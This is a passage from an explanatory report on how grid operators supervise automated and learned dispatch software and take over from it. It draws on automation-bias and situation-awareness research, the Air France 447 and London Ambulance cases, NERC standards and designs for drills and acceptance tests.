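A fallback is useful only if it still works despite the fault that stopped the algorithm. ERCOT's emergency base points need frequency control to reach the plants, and both run on the energy management system. The last stage of the procedure therefore relies on telephones and a company's own control system. ERCOT's June 2024 manual lists unannounced tests of constant frequency control, so companies have to be ready for it at any time.

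For each fallback, a company can list what it shares with the normal system:

| Shared element | How it can disable the fallback | A more independent arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The older forecast reads the same stale weather feed | A second supplier, or a forecast that uses only past demand |
| Software | A rerun repeats the error of the first run | The previous version, installed and ready to start |
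| Computers | One server failure stops both programs | Separate hardware at another site |
| Communication | Emergency base points cannot reach the plants | Telephone lines that do not use the same network |
| Default values | A placeholder for missing data distorts the result | Plausible defaults, with an alarm when the software uses one |

The alarm in the last row would have helped in August 2022, when the optimiser replaced many real values with defaults at once. That hardly ever happens in normal operation, so a simple count of the defaults in use could have identified the software as the likely source of the problem within one interval.

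Full independence is expensive and can cause its own errors. Two systems with separate data will sometimes disagree when nothing is wrong, and staff have to enter every new power plant in both. A reasonable compromise is for the systems to share what rarely fails and is easy to check, such as the list of plants, and to keep separate what changes often, such as software versions and forecasts.

### Taking over only a part

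Operators can often leave most of the dispatch to the algorithm and take over only the part that is wrong. The smallest such step in ERCOT's failure procedure is an emergency base point for one plant. The base point has a start time and a duration, so the operator and the plant's company both know when it ends.

Taking over a single *function* suits an error that affects only part of the calculation. On 10 August 2022, the incorrect results included the four reserve requirements. A control that let operators fix these at their 11:30 values would have removed the worst of the error while the optimiser continued to dispatch energy. It would not have corrected the separate limits on wind and solar farms in Queensland, and operators would first have had to work out which values to trust. AEMO's report does not mention such a control.

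Taking over one *region* suits a local problem, such as bad telemetry from the west of the grid. The operators run the western plants by hand and keep the region's export at an agreed level, say 500 MW. The algorithm treats that export as a constant and dispatches everything else. This split can waste money even when it works. If the west could supply another 100 MW at $20 less per megawatt-hour than plants elsewhere, fixing the export adds $2,000 an hour to the cost of generation. The operators also have to adjust the western plants whenever local demand changes, or the export drifts from the value the algorithm assumes.

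The company should also decide beforehand whether the algorithm or an operator relieves overloaded lines between the two areas. Otherwise, the algorithm may reduce output on one side while an operator reduces it on the other, leaving the grid short of power. Frequency is the same across the whole grid, so one controller has to hold it for both areas.

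## What goes wrong when people supervise an algorithm and take over from it

Even a well-designed fallback needs an operator who is ready to run it, and automation can make operators less ready. Bainbridge (1983) explained why in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on process industries such as chemical plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, which is usually the hardest part. The automation also removes the daily practice that would prepare people for that part.

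### Bainbridge's argument

Operators need practice because a grid, like a chemical plant, responds with a delay. Experienced plant operators bring a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while beginners overshoot and have to correct. An operator who has only monitored the automation for a long time may control the process like a beginner. In dispatch, such an operator might add 200 MW and see two minutes later that the frequency is still low, because the power plants need four minutes to respond. If the operator then adds another 200 MW, the grid ends up with 200 MW too much.

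Takeovers also tend to happen when something has already gone wrong. The operator then needs more skill and less other work than on an ordinary day, but usually has the opposite.

A company installs a computer because it decides faster or better than a person, and then asks a person to monitor its decisions. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". An operator can't verify the base points of more than a thousand generating units every five minutes, so they can only judge whether the overall result looks acceptable.

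The paper is an argument based on earlier studies of conventional controllers, so it doesn't show how large these effects are. Later experiments measured some of them.

### Approving without checking

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an *omission error*, the operator misses a problem because the software gave no warning. In a *commission error*, the operator follows wrong advice even though other information contradicts it. The NASA report *Automation* notes that companies introduced automated decision aids explicitly to reduce human error. Both kinds of error partly defeat that purpose.

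Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave students a simulated flying task with gauges that were always correct. Some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students with the aid responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time. If operators behaved the same way, they would stop only about one in three wrong dispatch plans. Professional operators have more knowledge and more at stake than students, but they also approve far more plans, most of them correct.

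There is little good evidence that adding a second person reduces these errors. In a follow-up experiment, *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (2000), Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews made them as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A second operator's approval of a dispatch plan therefore probably adds little if both operators look at the same screen. Having the second operator check different data, such as the power-flow calculation, would be more useful.

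Another remedy is to change what the software presents. Leyli-abadi and colleagues expect that the way GridOptions presents its plans will make operators less likely to rely on it too much or too little. They also describe an interface mode called "animation", which requires the operator to reflect or contribute. For example, the operator might have to name the line most at risk before seeing the software's plan. This takes time, so it suits a few important decisions.

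Checking a computer's work can make the result worse. Bainbridge cites a study in which people performed worse with a computer aid than without it. They made the decisions themselves anyway, and checking the computer added to their work.

### Noticing too late

People can't watch a screen where almost nothing happens for much more than half an hour and still notice a rare event, yet a shift can last 12 hours. Having operators write down readings doesn't solve this because, as Bainbridge points out, people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on partly automated cars as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often with the automation on, and some found about the same mental workload as in manual driving.

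Automation can also hide a growing problem by correcting its symptoms. In the earlier example of 400 MW of regulation reserve and demand rising by 40 MW a minute, an operator who watches only the frequency sees nothing unusual until the reserve runs out after ten minutes. An alarm that sounds when regulation has used 100 MW in one direction would alert the operator after two and a half minutes, leaving seven and a half minutes to respond. Regulation moves up and down in normal operation, so the company would have to set the alarm level high enough to avoid constant false alarms.

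Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems "should fail obviously". When a learned model loses accuracy over months, the failure is harder to detect than a sudden one.

Short periods of manual work can help too. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, had people fly a simulator while automation monitored the engines. Participants rarely noticed when the automation failed. Those who then monitored the engines by hand for ten minutes afterwards caught significantly more failures than those whose automation stayed on throughout. The experiment lasted 90 minutes, so it doesn't show how often an operator on a long shift would need such a period.

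Bainbridge similarly suggests a short period of hands-on control in each shift. Dispatching the whole Texas grid by hand for practice would be expensive and risky, but an operator could dispatch a few plants in one region while the algorithm dispatches the rest.

### Understanding an inherited situation

A person who takes over needs to know what the grid is doing now, how it got there and what is likely to happen next. Psychologists call this *situation awareness*. People who control a process by hand build this awareness as they work. In the plants Bainbridge describes, manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

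The example of the overloaded line allowed 10 minutes for understanding and deciding. If that step took 15 to 30 minutes, the takeover would need 32 to 47 minutes instead of 27. This estimate is pessimistic because a dispatch operator is already in the room when the problem starts, though the operator may not be following what the algorithm does.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had participants choose routes with the help of an expert system, then continue without it when it failed. Expert systems are an older form of AI that applies rules written by specialists. Participants with lower situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. How much control participants had kept strongly affected their awareness. Endsley and Kiris think the most likely reason is that people process information passively when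 the software makes the decisions.

In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues looked for the same pattern, in which more automation helps while it works but does more harm when it fails. They call it the *lumberjack effect*, because taller trees fall harder. They measured it with a rank correlation, which is +1 if more automation always goes with a better result and −1 if it always goes with a worse one.

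| Measure | Experiments with data | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The harm after a failure was much greater when the automation chose actions than when it only supplied information. In experiments that compared the two, the degree of automation had a correlation of −0.90 with manual performance after a failure, but only two experiments provided data for that figure. The method also counted only whether differences were statistically significant, so it can't show how many seconds or errors a higher degree of automation adds.

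A learned forecast is probably safer to depend on than a learned dispatcher, because a forecast gives operators information while a dispatcher chooses actions. This distinction is less relevant to replacing SCED with a learned optimiser. SCED already chooses the actions, so its operators already face the difficulty of supervising an algorithm that does so.

The experiments also disagree about which tasks people should keep. In Endsley and Kaber (1999), *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, 30 people did a simulated control task at different levels of automation. While the system worked, it helped most to have software carry out decisions, but people then recovered worse from failures. They had higher situation awareness and lower workload when software chose between the options. This offers some support for having TenneT's operators carry out GridOptions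 plans themselves, although doing so slows them down.

### Briefing the person who takes over

Hospitals provide better evidence on handovers, because doctors pass patients to colleagues at every change of shift. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer and colleagues, 2014) studied 10,740 admissions to nine children's hospitals before and after they introduced a structured briefing. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell from 4.7 to 3.3. Handovers took about as long as before.

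The hospitals introduced the briefing together with training and a campaign among staff, and there was no control group, so the format may account for only part of the improvement. Both sides of the handover were also human. The format nevertheless adapts easily to dispatch:

| Part of the briefing | In a hospital | Example for dispatch |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How ill the patient is | A line will overload at 14:25 unless someone acts |
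| Summary | What has happened so far | The algorithm has reconfigured three substations since 13:00 and cut one plant by 60 MW |
| Actions | What to do, and by when | Call the plants by 14:25 |
| Contingencies | What may go wrong, and what to do then | If wind output drops by another 200 MW, release reserves |
| Repeat-back | The receiving doctor restates the main points | The operator restates them to the shift supervisor |

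The summary is especially important after a learned dispatcher has made many changes. The runner-up in RTE's competition, for example, had moved its simulated grid far from the normal layout before it failed in January. An operator taking over that grid would first need a list of everything that had changed.

Because an algorithm can't write a briefing after it has failed, the software should prepare one in every cycle, so the latest version is at most a few minutes old, and store it on a separate computer. The repeat-back needs a second person, because a program that only displays text can't detect whether the operator has misunderstood the briefing.

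### Does more automation always reduce awareness?

Professional crews may not lose situation awareness with more automation, as students do in a laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale control room simulator. They carried out procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. With more automation, the operators' situation awareness rose, and they performed no worse when equipment failed.

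In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a reply published the same year, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues raise several objections. The most serious is that the computer support never failed. A valve failed to close instead, and software that helps a crew handle such faults might well improve the crew's response. They add that the awareness test measured whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew the current values. With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment might have missed a real drop in performance. The operators' own ratings also suggested that more automation left them further out of the loop.

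However, Jamieson and Skraaning make a strong point about the older evidence in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*: only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used people other than students. They list those four together with their own. Four experiments on the combined list measured awareness, and none found that it fell with more automation. Only one, with air traffic controllers, tested manual performance after a failure, and it found no effect.

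This evidence suggests that more automation does not necessarily make a trained crew less aware while the software works, particularly if the display keeps showing what the software is doing and why. The meta-analysis did not find that better displays reduced the harm, but it had too few experiments to rule that out. The evidence also does not show that a trained crew could easily take over when the software fails. A company can test this by making its dispatch software fail in a simulator, with its own operators and displays.

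### How long drivers take

Driving studies have measured takeovers far more often than control-room studies have. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or looking away from the road. They were faster in urgent situations, after a previous takeover in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration.

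The slowest people can take several times as long as the typical person to take over. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, had 26 drivers resume control in a simulator at 70 miles per hour, with no emergency. Drivers who had only been watching the road took a median of 4.6 seconds, but the slowest took almost 26 seconds. If the 10 minutes for understanding and deciding in dispatch had the same spread, the slowest operator would need nearly an hour. The ratio is unlikely to be the same in a control room, but a company should time more than a few of its operators and plan for the slow ones.

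People also take over better when they are asked to earlier. *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (Gold et al., 2013) compared drivers warned 5 seconds before they reached an obstacle with drivers warned 7 seconds before. Those given 5 seconds reacted faster but checked their mirrors less and braked more. Measuring only how quickly control room operators respond could therefore make a rushed takeover look like a good one.

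These driving studies can't provide takeover times for dispatch. A driver can see the road and usually has one vehicle to control, while a dispatch team has to reconstruct the state of a large network from screens. Many driving studies stop timing when the driver touches the steering wheel or brakes. The equivalent in a control room would be blocking the algorithm's output, which takes seconds and comes before the slow part of the takeover. The 27-minute takeover in the example is 600 times as long as the average in the driving studies. Fatigue, telephone calls and disagreements between desks have little effect in a few seconds but may determine whether a takeover of that length succeeds.

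### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic after its autopilot, a conventional automated system, disconnected. All 228 people on board died. The French investigation bureau BEA reconstructed the flight in its *Final Report* (2012).

Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected because the speed readings no longer agreed. The loss of valid readings also switched off the protection that normally prevents pilots from stalling the aircraft. In a stall, the wings lose much of their lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. A pilot has to lower the nose to recover, but the pilot flying raised it.

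| Time | Since the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | 0 seconds | The autopilot disconnects and a copilot takes the controls |
| 02:10:51 | 46 seconds | The stall warning starts to sound continuously |
| 02:11:37 | 1 minute 32 seconds | The other copilot takes control, but the first takes it back without announcing it |
| 02:11:42 | 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns from his rest |
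| 02:11:45 | 1 minute 40 seconds | The stall warning stops, although the aircraft is still stalled |
| 02:14:28 | 4 minutes 23 seconds | The recording ends |

The pilots noticed the handover immediately, and the copilot said he had the controls, but they did not understand the situation. The system displayed a series of fault messages, none of which directly indicated that the speed readings were unreliable. The BEA concluded that the crew never recognised the stall. A dispatch algorithm that only reports "no solution" would leave its operator in a similar position.

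The stall warning made matters worse. It stopped when the measured speed dropped below 60 knots, because its designers considered such readings invalid. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed reading became valid again and the warning came back, only to stop when he raised the nose. A warning system for dispatch should therefore never treat missing or implausible data as a sign that everything is normal.

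Some of the automation also kept displaying guidance. The flight director, a display that shows pilots how to steer, disappeared and reappeared several times, and at times it showed a nose-up command. The BEA thought this may have influenced the pilot. After a takeover, a control room should hide the failed algorithm's recommendations or clearly mark them as untrustworthy.

The captain had left the cockpit about eight minutes before the autopilot disconnected. The copilots had briefed each other, but the captain had only implied which of them would replace him. When he came back, the aircraft was already falling fast, and he had to work out what had happened from confusing instruments and two colleagues who did not understand it either. Control rooms also commonly call in a senior person when something goes wrong, but this helps much less if nobody can explain the situation.

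People study Air France 447 because it ended so badly, but other crews had lost their speed readings in similar conditions and kept control. The accident shows how these difficulties can combine, but a single case can't establish how often they do. A grid operator normally has more time than the Air France pilots had, can ask several desks for help and does not face the same physical danger. But the pilots had one aircraft to stabilise, while a dispatch team may have to keep many plants and lines within their limits for hours.

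### Who or what is in control

During the last minutes of Air France 447, both copilots tried to control the aircraft without clearly agreeing who was flying it. The same confusion can arise in a control room between operators, or between an operator and the software. If the transmission desk asks a plant to reduce output to protect a line while the Real-Time Desk asks it to increase output to hold the frequency, each desk may assume the other's order is out of date.

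ERCOT deals with this one order at a time by having the company repeat the order back. Inside the control room, the shift supervisor would also have to announce who holds authority over which plants. In their work on highly automated nuclear plants, Jamieson and Skraaning ask whether one crew member should communicate with the automation or the whole crew should hear the exchange. They found no useful answer in the research. Having one designated person avoids conflicting commands, but colleagues can notice a mistake if they hear the exchange.

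*Mode confusion* means mistaking which mode the automation is in. A presentation by SA Technologies lists it as a possible factor in the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have meant to enter a descent angle of 3.3 degrees but entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute. At 145 knots, a 3.3-degree descent is about 850 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have descended almost four times as fast as intended. The display showed the angle as 3.3 and the rate as 33. Airbus later changed it to show the descent rate with four digits.

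A dispatch screen can cause the same kind of error if one field accepts both an output level and a change in output. Suppose an operator wants to raise a plant's output from 200 MW to 240 MW. If the operator types 240 while the field is set to "change", the order becomes 440 MW. A limit check would not catch this if the plant can produce 500 MW. Separate fields for the two kinds of entry would prevent the error, as would a confirmation that shows both the old and new levels.

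Simple labels for the degree of automation may not help much. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, according to which several airlines defined fixed levels of automation for their pilots but later gave them up, because pilots can combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions in ways that don't form a single scale. The same is true in dispatch, where an operator may have taken over two plants and overridden a forecast while SCED runs everything else. Someone told only that the system was "partly automatic" would learn very little.

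### Too much work at once

People tend to take over when they are busiest. Bainbridge cites an observation that people let the computer do most of the work when loads were light, but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. Taking over may be reasonable if the heavy load comes from a problem the computer handles badly. But the operator then has to do the computer's work as well as everything else.

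The studies in her paper suggest that people who take over should leave on the parts of the automation that still work. People controlled a single simple process better by hand, but they performed better with an autopilot in the more complex setting of a simulated cockpit. Pilots who faced an emergency on board also reported planning further ahead with the autopilot on, probably because it freed them to think. For dispatch, this supports partial takeovers, such as replacing only a bad forecast.

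Crews are no better than individuals at catching the software's errors, but a second operator can take on part of the work. If 20 plants each need a one-minute call, a lone operator is on the telephone for 20 minutes and can hardly watch the grid. Two operators sharing the calls finish in ten minutes, but nobody watches the grid in the meantime. It may be better for one to make all the calls while the other monitors the frequency and line flows and decides which plant to call next. The calls still take 20 minutes, but the operators can adjust the later ones if the situation changes.

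This division of labour is only an inference from Air France 447 and general practice, and a company would have to test it. The second operator also has to be free, and the staff of ERCOT's other desks may be busy in an emergency.

### Intervening when it isn't necessary

Operators can also take over too often. Bainbridge mentions a plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She links this to how much people's confidence and status depend on their skill, and to the boredom of a job with responsibility but little to do. In dispatch, an unnecessary takeover raises costs and puts the grid through two handovers.

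Simply believing that a partner is an AI may change how people act. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025) had teams of three steer a simulated spacecraft through rings in virtual reality. Each member controlled one part of the movement and saw only part of the view. Ten teams had three human participants. In another 12, the researchers told two participants that the third member was an advanced AI named Alice, but a human expert played Alice.

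The teams with Alice passed through fewer rings than the all-human teams, even though their third member was an expert. Their human members used the controls more than members of the all-human teams did, although Alice acted about as often as the human in the same role. Participants trusted Alice more over time, but the gap in performance did not close. The two kinds of team did not differ significantly on easy tasks.

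Qin and colleagues suggest that the extra control actions and a lack of communication both contributed. Lack of communication can't fully explain the result, because the all-human teams also did better in rounds when nobody was allowed to speak. The researchers tested the two kinds of team in separate phases with different participants, so differences between the groups may also have contributed. Steering a spacecraft is also much faster than dispatch. Still, the experiment gives a reason to record how often operators correct the software needlessly, as well as how often they fail to correct it.

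Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, describe the decision mathematically. A person can stop a learned agent and control the system for a fixed number of steps, at a fixed cost for each takeover. In its simplest form, this gives the rule:

*take over if expected gain per step × number of steps > cost of the takeover*

Suppose a takeover of SCED lasts an hour, or 12 cycles, and costs $15,000 in larger safety margins and extra work. The takeover is worthwhile only if the operator expects to improve the dispatch by more than $1,250 per cycle. To estimate that improvement, the operator has to know where the algorithm performs badly.

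Menkes and colleagues show people examples of the agent's behaviour beforehand, because explaining each decision as it happens may take too long and earlier experiments had found that explanations of individual recommendations didn't always help. Their agent drove a simulated car well in three of four lanes but badly in the leftmost one. A program chose the five episodes from which another model could best predict the agent's actions. Among 160 participants, those who saw well-chosen episodes were better at picking the situations in which to take over than those who saw poorly chosen ones.

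The participants chose between paused scenes rather than taking over a moving car. Every group saw examples, so the test shows that good examples are better than bad ones, but not whether examples are better than none. In an earlier pilot study, participants paid too much attention to collisions and overlooked differences in speed and lane changes. If a company shows its operators only the dispatch algorithm's worst failures, they could focus too much on those failures in the same way, and might take over whenever a situation resembles one. The examples should also include difficult situations that the algorithm handled well.

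## Training, drills and acceptance tests

After ten years of automatic dispatch, a control room may have operators who have never dispatched a power plant by hand outside a classroom. They can still take over if enough of them are on shift, their data are current and they have practised recently. Staffing, data and practice can all deteriorate unnoticed, because nobody needs to dispatch by hand on an ordinary day.

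### Enough people and current data

A control room desk needs an operator 168 hours a week. An operator who works 40 hours a week but spends 15% of them on leave or in training is available for 34, so one desk needs about five people. A company that wants a second person on every shift to make the telephone calls during manual dispatch therefore has to hire about five more operators or train people from other desks. Training people from other desks is cheaper, but it works only if those desks can spare someone in an emergency.

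In *Envisioning 21st Century Mixed-Initiative Operations for Energy Systems*, Lew, Boring and Ulrich (2022) question whether operators need to be present all the time. They argue that people who have nothing to do 99.9% of the time are only superficially vigilant, and compare them with system administrators, who keep computers running without watching them constantly. Their argument concerns small reactors that have been shown to run with little oversight, and they expect large plants to remain highly vigilant. On-call staff would not work for dispatch either, because the regulation reserve in the earlier example runs out after ten minutes, and an operator called from home might not have arrived by then.

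The operators also need data that remain available when the dispatch software fails:

- each plant's output, limits and ramp rate, with the telephone number of the company that represents it;
- the plants in order of cost;
- the limits of the main lines and the prepared plans for relieving them;
- the dispatch schedule for the next few hours.

A program can export all this to a separate computer and a printer every hour. If demand is rising by 40 MW a minute, the exported output figures are 1,200 MW out of date after half an hour, so the operators also need the schedule. Telephone numbers change less often, but someone has to call them from time to time to check that they still work.

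### The London Ambulance Service in 1992

On 26 October 1992, the London Ambulance Service switched to computer dispatch across the city. Conventional software tracked the ambulances and chose which one to send, a job people had done by hand. The service covered 6.8 million people and handled 2,000 to 2,500 calls on a typical day, according to Lew and colleagues.

South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) found that the computer system did what its designers had intended on the first two days and did not fail technically, but that its design had fatal flaws. The software needed near-perfect information about where each ambulance was and whether it was free, but crews' status reports and vehicle locations could be late or wrong. These errors produced more exception messages for staff to deal with, which led to more enquiries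 and repeat calls. The software did not recognise many of the repeat calls as duplicates.

Delays therefore created more work, which caused further delays. If a third of 2,400 callers ring back once, staff have 800 more calls to answer for the same number of patients. According to The Independent's *Report prompts resignation of ambulance boss*, some calls disappeared, several ambulances went to the same incident and others took hours to arrive. In Parliament, the Health Secretary blamed "exceptional circumstances" (Hansard, 1992), but the inquiry found that neither day had an exceptional number of emergencies or patients.

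The staff were badly placed to take over. Managers had decided to use only the computer's allocations, although these had not proved fully reliable. They had also rearranged the control room, so staff sat in unfamiliar positions, had no paper backup and found it harder to work with colleagues who had previously helped them solve problems. Training had been incomplete and inconsistent.

Lew and colleagues write that the service had returned to partly manual dispatch by 27 October. On 4 November, the system crashed. They attribute the crash to a minor programming error, a memory leak, in which a program gradually uses up the computer's memory. A backup server should have taken over automatically, but nobody had tested the changeover adequately. The whole system went down, and operators went back to pen and paper.

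The inquiry stated that no coroner's court had found that a late ambulance caused a patient's death. It recommended fully tested backups and introducing any future system in steps. A drill before 26 October would probably have revealed both the missing paper and the faulty changeover. The memory leak would have been harder to find because a program with a leak can run normally for days. The software therefore also needs a test that lasts for weeks.

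The service's dispatch software failed again years later (London Ambulance Service, *Report on the New Year's Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage*, 2017). By then the service had layered contingency plans that covered IT failures. Staff have to keep practising the fallback for as long as the software is in use.

### What NERC requires

FERC, the US federal energy regulator, has approved two NERC standards that cover training and the loss of a control centre. *Standards Update* (Coyne, 2026) lists no new version of either among the standards that, as of late August 2026, had recently taken effect or were due to do so.

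NERC's *Operations Personnel Training*, standard PER-005-2, requires each company to list the real-time tasks that matter for reliability and to base its training on them. The company must review the list and evaluate the training programme every calendar year. It must verify at least once that each operator can perform each assigned task, and again within six months if a task changes or is added.

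Companies responsible for limits whose violation could cause a widespread outage must also provide emergency training on a simulator or similar technology. An earlier version of the standard required at least 32 hours of emergency training a year, but the current one sets no minimum.

"At least once" is a weak requirement for a skill that people rarely use. An operator who showed in 2016 that they could dispatch by hand would still count as verified in 2026 if the task had not changed. The company also decides whether manual dispatch is on its list. If it installs a learned dispatcher and treats this as a change to the operators' tasks, it has six months to verify their abilities, and the dispatcher may already be running during that time. The standard covers staff at generation companies who develop instructions for their plants, but not those who only pass instructions on, so some of the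 people who answer the telephone during manual dispatch may have no training under it.

After the 2003 blackout, the investigating task force urged NERC to require training for operators, their supervisors and IT support staff in recognising and responding to abnormal activity in automated systems, according to a later FERC rulemaking. PER-005-2 does not explicitly require this training, although a company could add it to its own task list.

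NERC's *Loss of Control Center Functionality*, standard EOP-008-2, requires a company to test its backup control centre once a year by timing the changeover and running the backup for at least two continuous hours. If the company loses its main control centre, the backup must be fully running within two hours. The main and backup functions must not depend on each other, and certified operators must staff the backup. Both sites must have a copy of the plan for losing the main centre, and the company must update that plan within 60 days of a change.

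A company can pass this test without any manual dispatch, because the backup site may run the same algorithm, with the same errors. Two hours is also far too long to leave dispatch unattended. If demand rose by 40 MW a minute, the gap between supply and demand would reach 4,800 MW in that time. The plan must cover how to manage risks during the changeover, but the standard sets no shorter deadline for restoring dispatch.

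The annual test's format is still useful. A company could add two hours of manual dispatch to the test and measure how long operators take to start.

### How quickly skills fade

CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose the manual skills they need when it fails. The most direct measurements of such a loss come from medicine. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues looked at 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres who examined patients' bowels for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI that points out possible growths.

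The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The drop was 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

This was an observational study, so the AI may not have caused the drop. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors or patients to groups, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. The season or an existing trend could also have contributed. The review found no other study with direct evidence of skill loss and treats the result as an early signal.

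A Norwegian trial suggests the opposite. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
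|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last phases, once the researchers accounted for other factors in the inexperienced group. The inexperienced doctors did better with AI but did not clearly keep the improvement. But the trial was too small to rule out a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval ranges from about 23%, which would be a drop, to about 31%, which would be a rise. Some inexperienced doctors also did very few examinations in the last phase, and one did only 14.

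The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other, since they measured different things and the Polish centres had been using AI routinely. Both covered months of AI use, whereas a dispatch operator may go years without dispatching by hand. The doctors also kept performing the examination themselves while the AI pointed things out. An operator who supervises a dispatch algorithm gets less practice, so skill loss could be greater in dispatch, but no measurements confirm this.

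A company should time its operators in a standard set of manual dispatch exercises before it installs a learned dispatcher and every six months afterward. If the times get longer, operators need more frequent practice.

### An acceptance test

An auditor can check whether a takeover works by causing the problems it is meant to handle. The company and the auditor should agree on the pass marks beforehand, based on the time budget. Most of the test should run in a simulator that uses a copy of the live dispatch software.

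| Test | What the auditor does | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced takeover | Blocks the algorithm's output on a randomly chosen shift | Operators reach stable manual control within the time budget |
| Corrupted forecast | Freezes the weather data, or makes the demand forecast 400 MW too low | The software warns in time and operators correct or replace the forecast |
| Silent failure | Makes the algorithm send plausible but wrong base points, with its warnings switched off | Operators notice from other information and block the output |
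| False warning | Sends a warning about a sound forecast | Operators check it and leave the algorithm running |
| Return to automatic control | Offers operators either a repaired algorithm or one that is still faulty | Operators release only the repaired one, and no plant's target jumps |

The shift should be chosen at random because a company that knows the date will put its best people on duty. The draw should include nights and the half-hour around a shift change. Operators should use only the staff, telephone lists and printouts in the room.

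Some corrupted forecasts should contain errors that the reserve can easily cover. The software should not interrupt the operator for these. Without them, a detector that warns about every small error would get a perfect score. The false-warning test is included because operators could likewise pass the other takeover tests by switching to manual at every warning.

Silent failure is probably the hardest test. The auditor could replay the Australian error of August 2022, in which the optimiser replaced real values with defaults, or introduce a smaller error that leaves prices normal. The auditor could also stop the alarm software and see whether the watchdog notifies the operators.

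Each crew should face at least five decisions, in random order, about whether to return to automatic control. One correct decision proves little because an operator who guesses is right half the time, but the chance of guessing correctly five times in a row is about 3%.

### Measuring the result

The auditor needs five measures:

- *Warning lead time* runs from the moment the warning appears on the operator's screen to the moment harm would occur if nobody acted.
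- *Time to stable manual control* starts with the warning or, if there is none, with the fault. It ends at the start of the first 15 minutes in which people choose the base points, the frequency stays in its normal band and all line flows stay within their limits.
- *Missed warnings* are unreliable predictions for which the software gives no warning, or gives one too late to act on. The auditor reports them as a share of all unreliable predictions.
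- *False warnings* are warnings about reliable predictions. The auditor reports their number per shift and their share of all warnings.
- *Constraint violations* are breaches of a limit. The auditor records the size and duration of each.

The 15 minutes are an assumption. With a much shorter period, a brief lucky moment could count as stable control.

The following record of one simulated drill is invented.

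| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | The auditor freezes the wind data |
| 14:09 | The warning appears |
| 14:12 | The operator blocks the algorithm's output |
| 14:25 | A line exceeds its 400 MW limit by 10 MW |
| 14:31 | The flow is back within the limit and stable manual control begins |
| 14:40 | A relay would have disconnected the line if nobody had acted |

The warning lead time is 31 minutes and the time to stable manual control is 22 minutes, which leaves a margin of 9 minutes. If the auditor had stopped the clock when the operator blocked the algorithm, the takeover would have seemed to take only 3 minutes. To find out when the relay would have acted, the auditor reruns the scenario with nobody intervening, which is possible only in a simulator.

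The constraint violation is 10 MW for six minutes. An overload of 60 MW for one minute would involve the same energy but could pose a very different risk, so the auditor should report size and duration separately. Running the scenario with a working algorithm also helps, because if that run violates the same limit, the operators may not be to blame.

### What a series of successful drills proves

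A company that completes 30 drills without a failure can't conclude that its takeovers never fail. If *p* is the true failure rate, the probability of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that the drills leave open, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this probability is 5%:

*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

For 30 drills, the result is 9.5%. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of drills.

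| Drills without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

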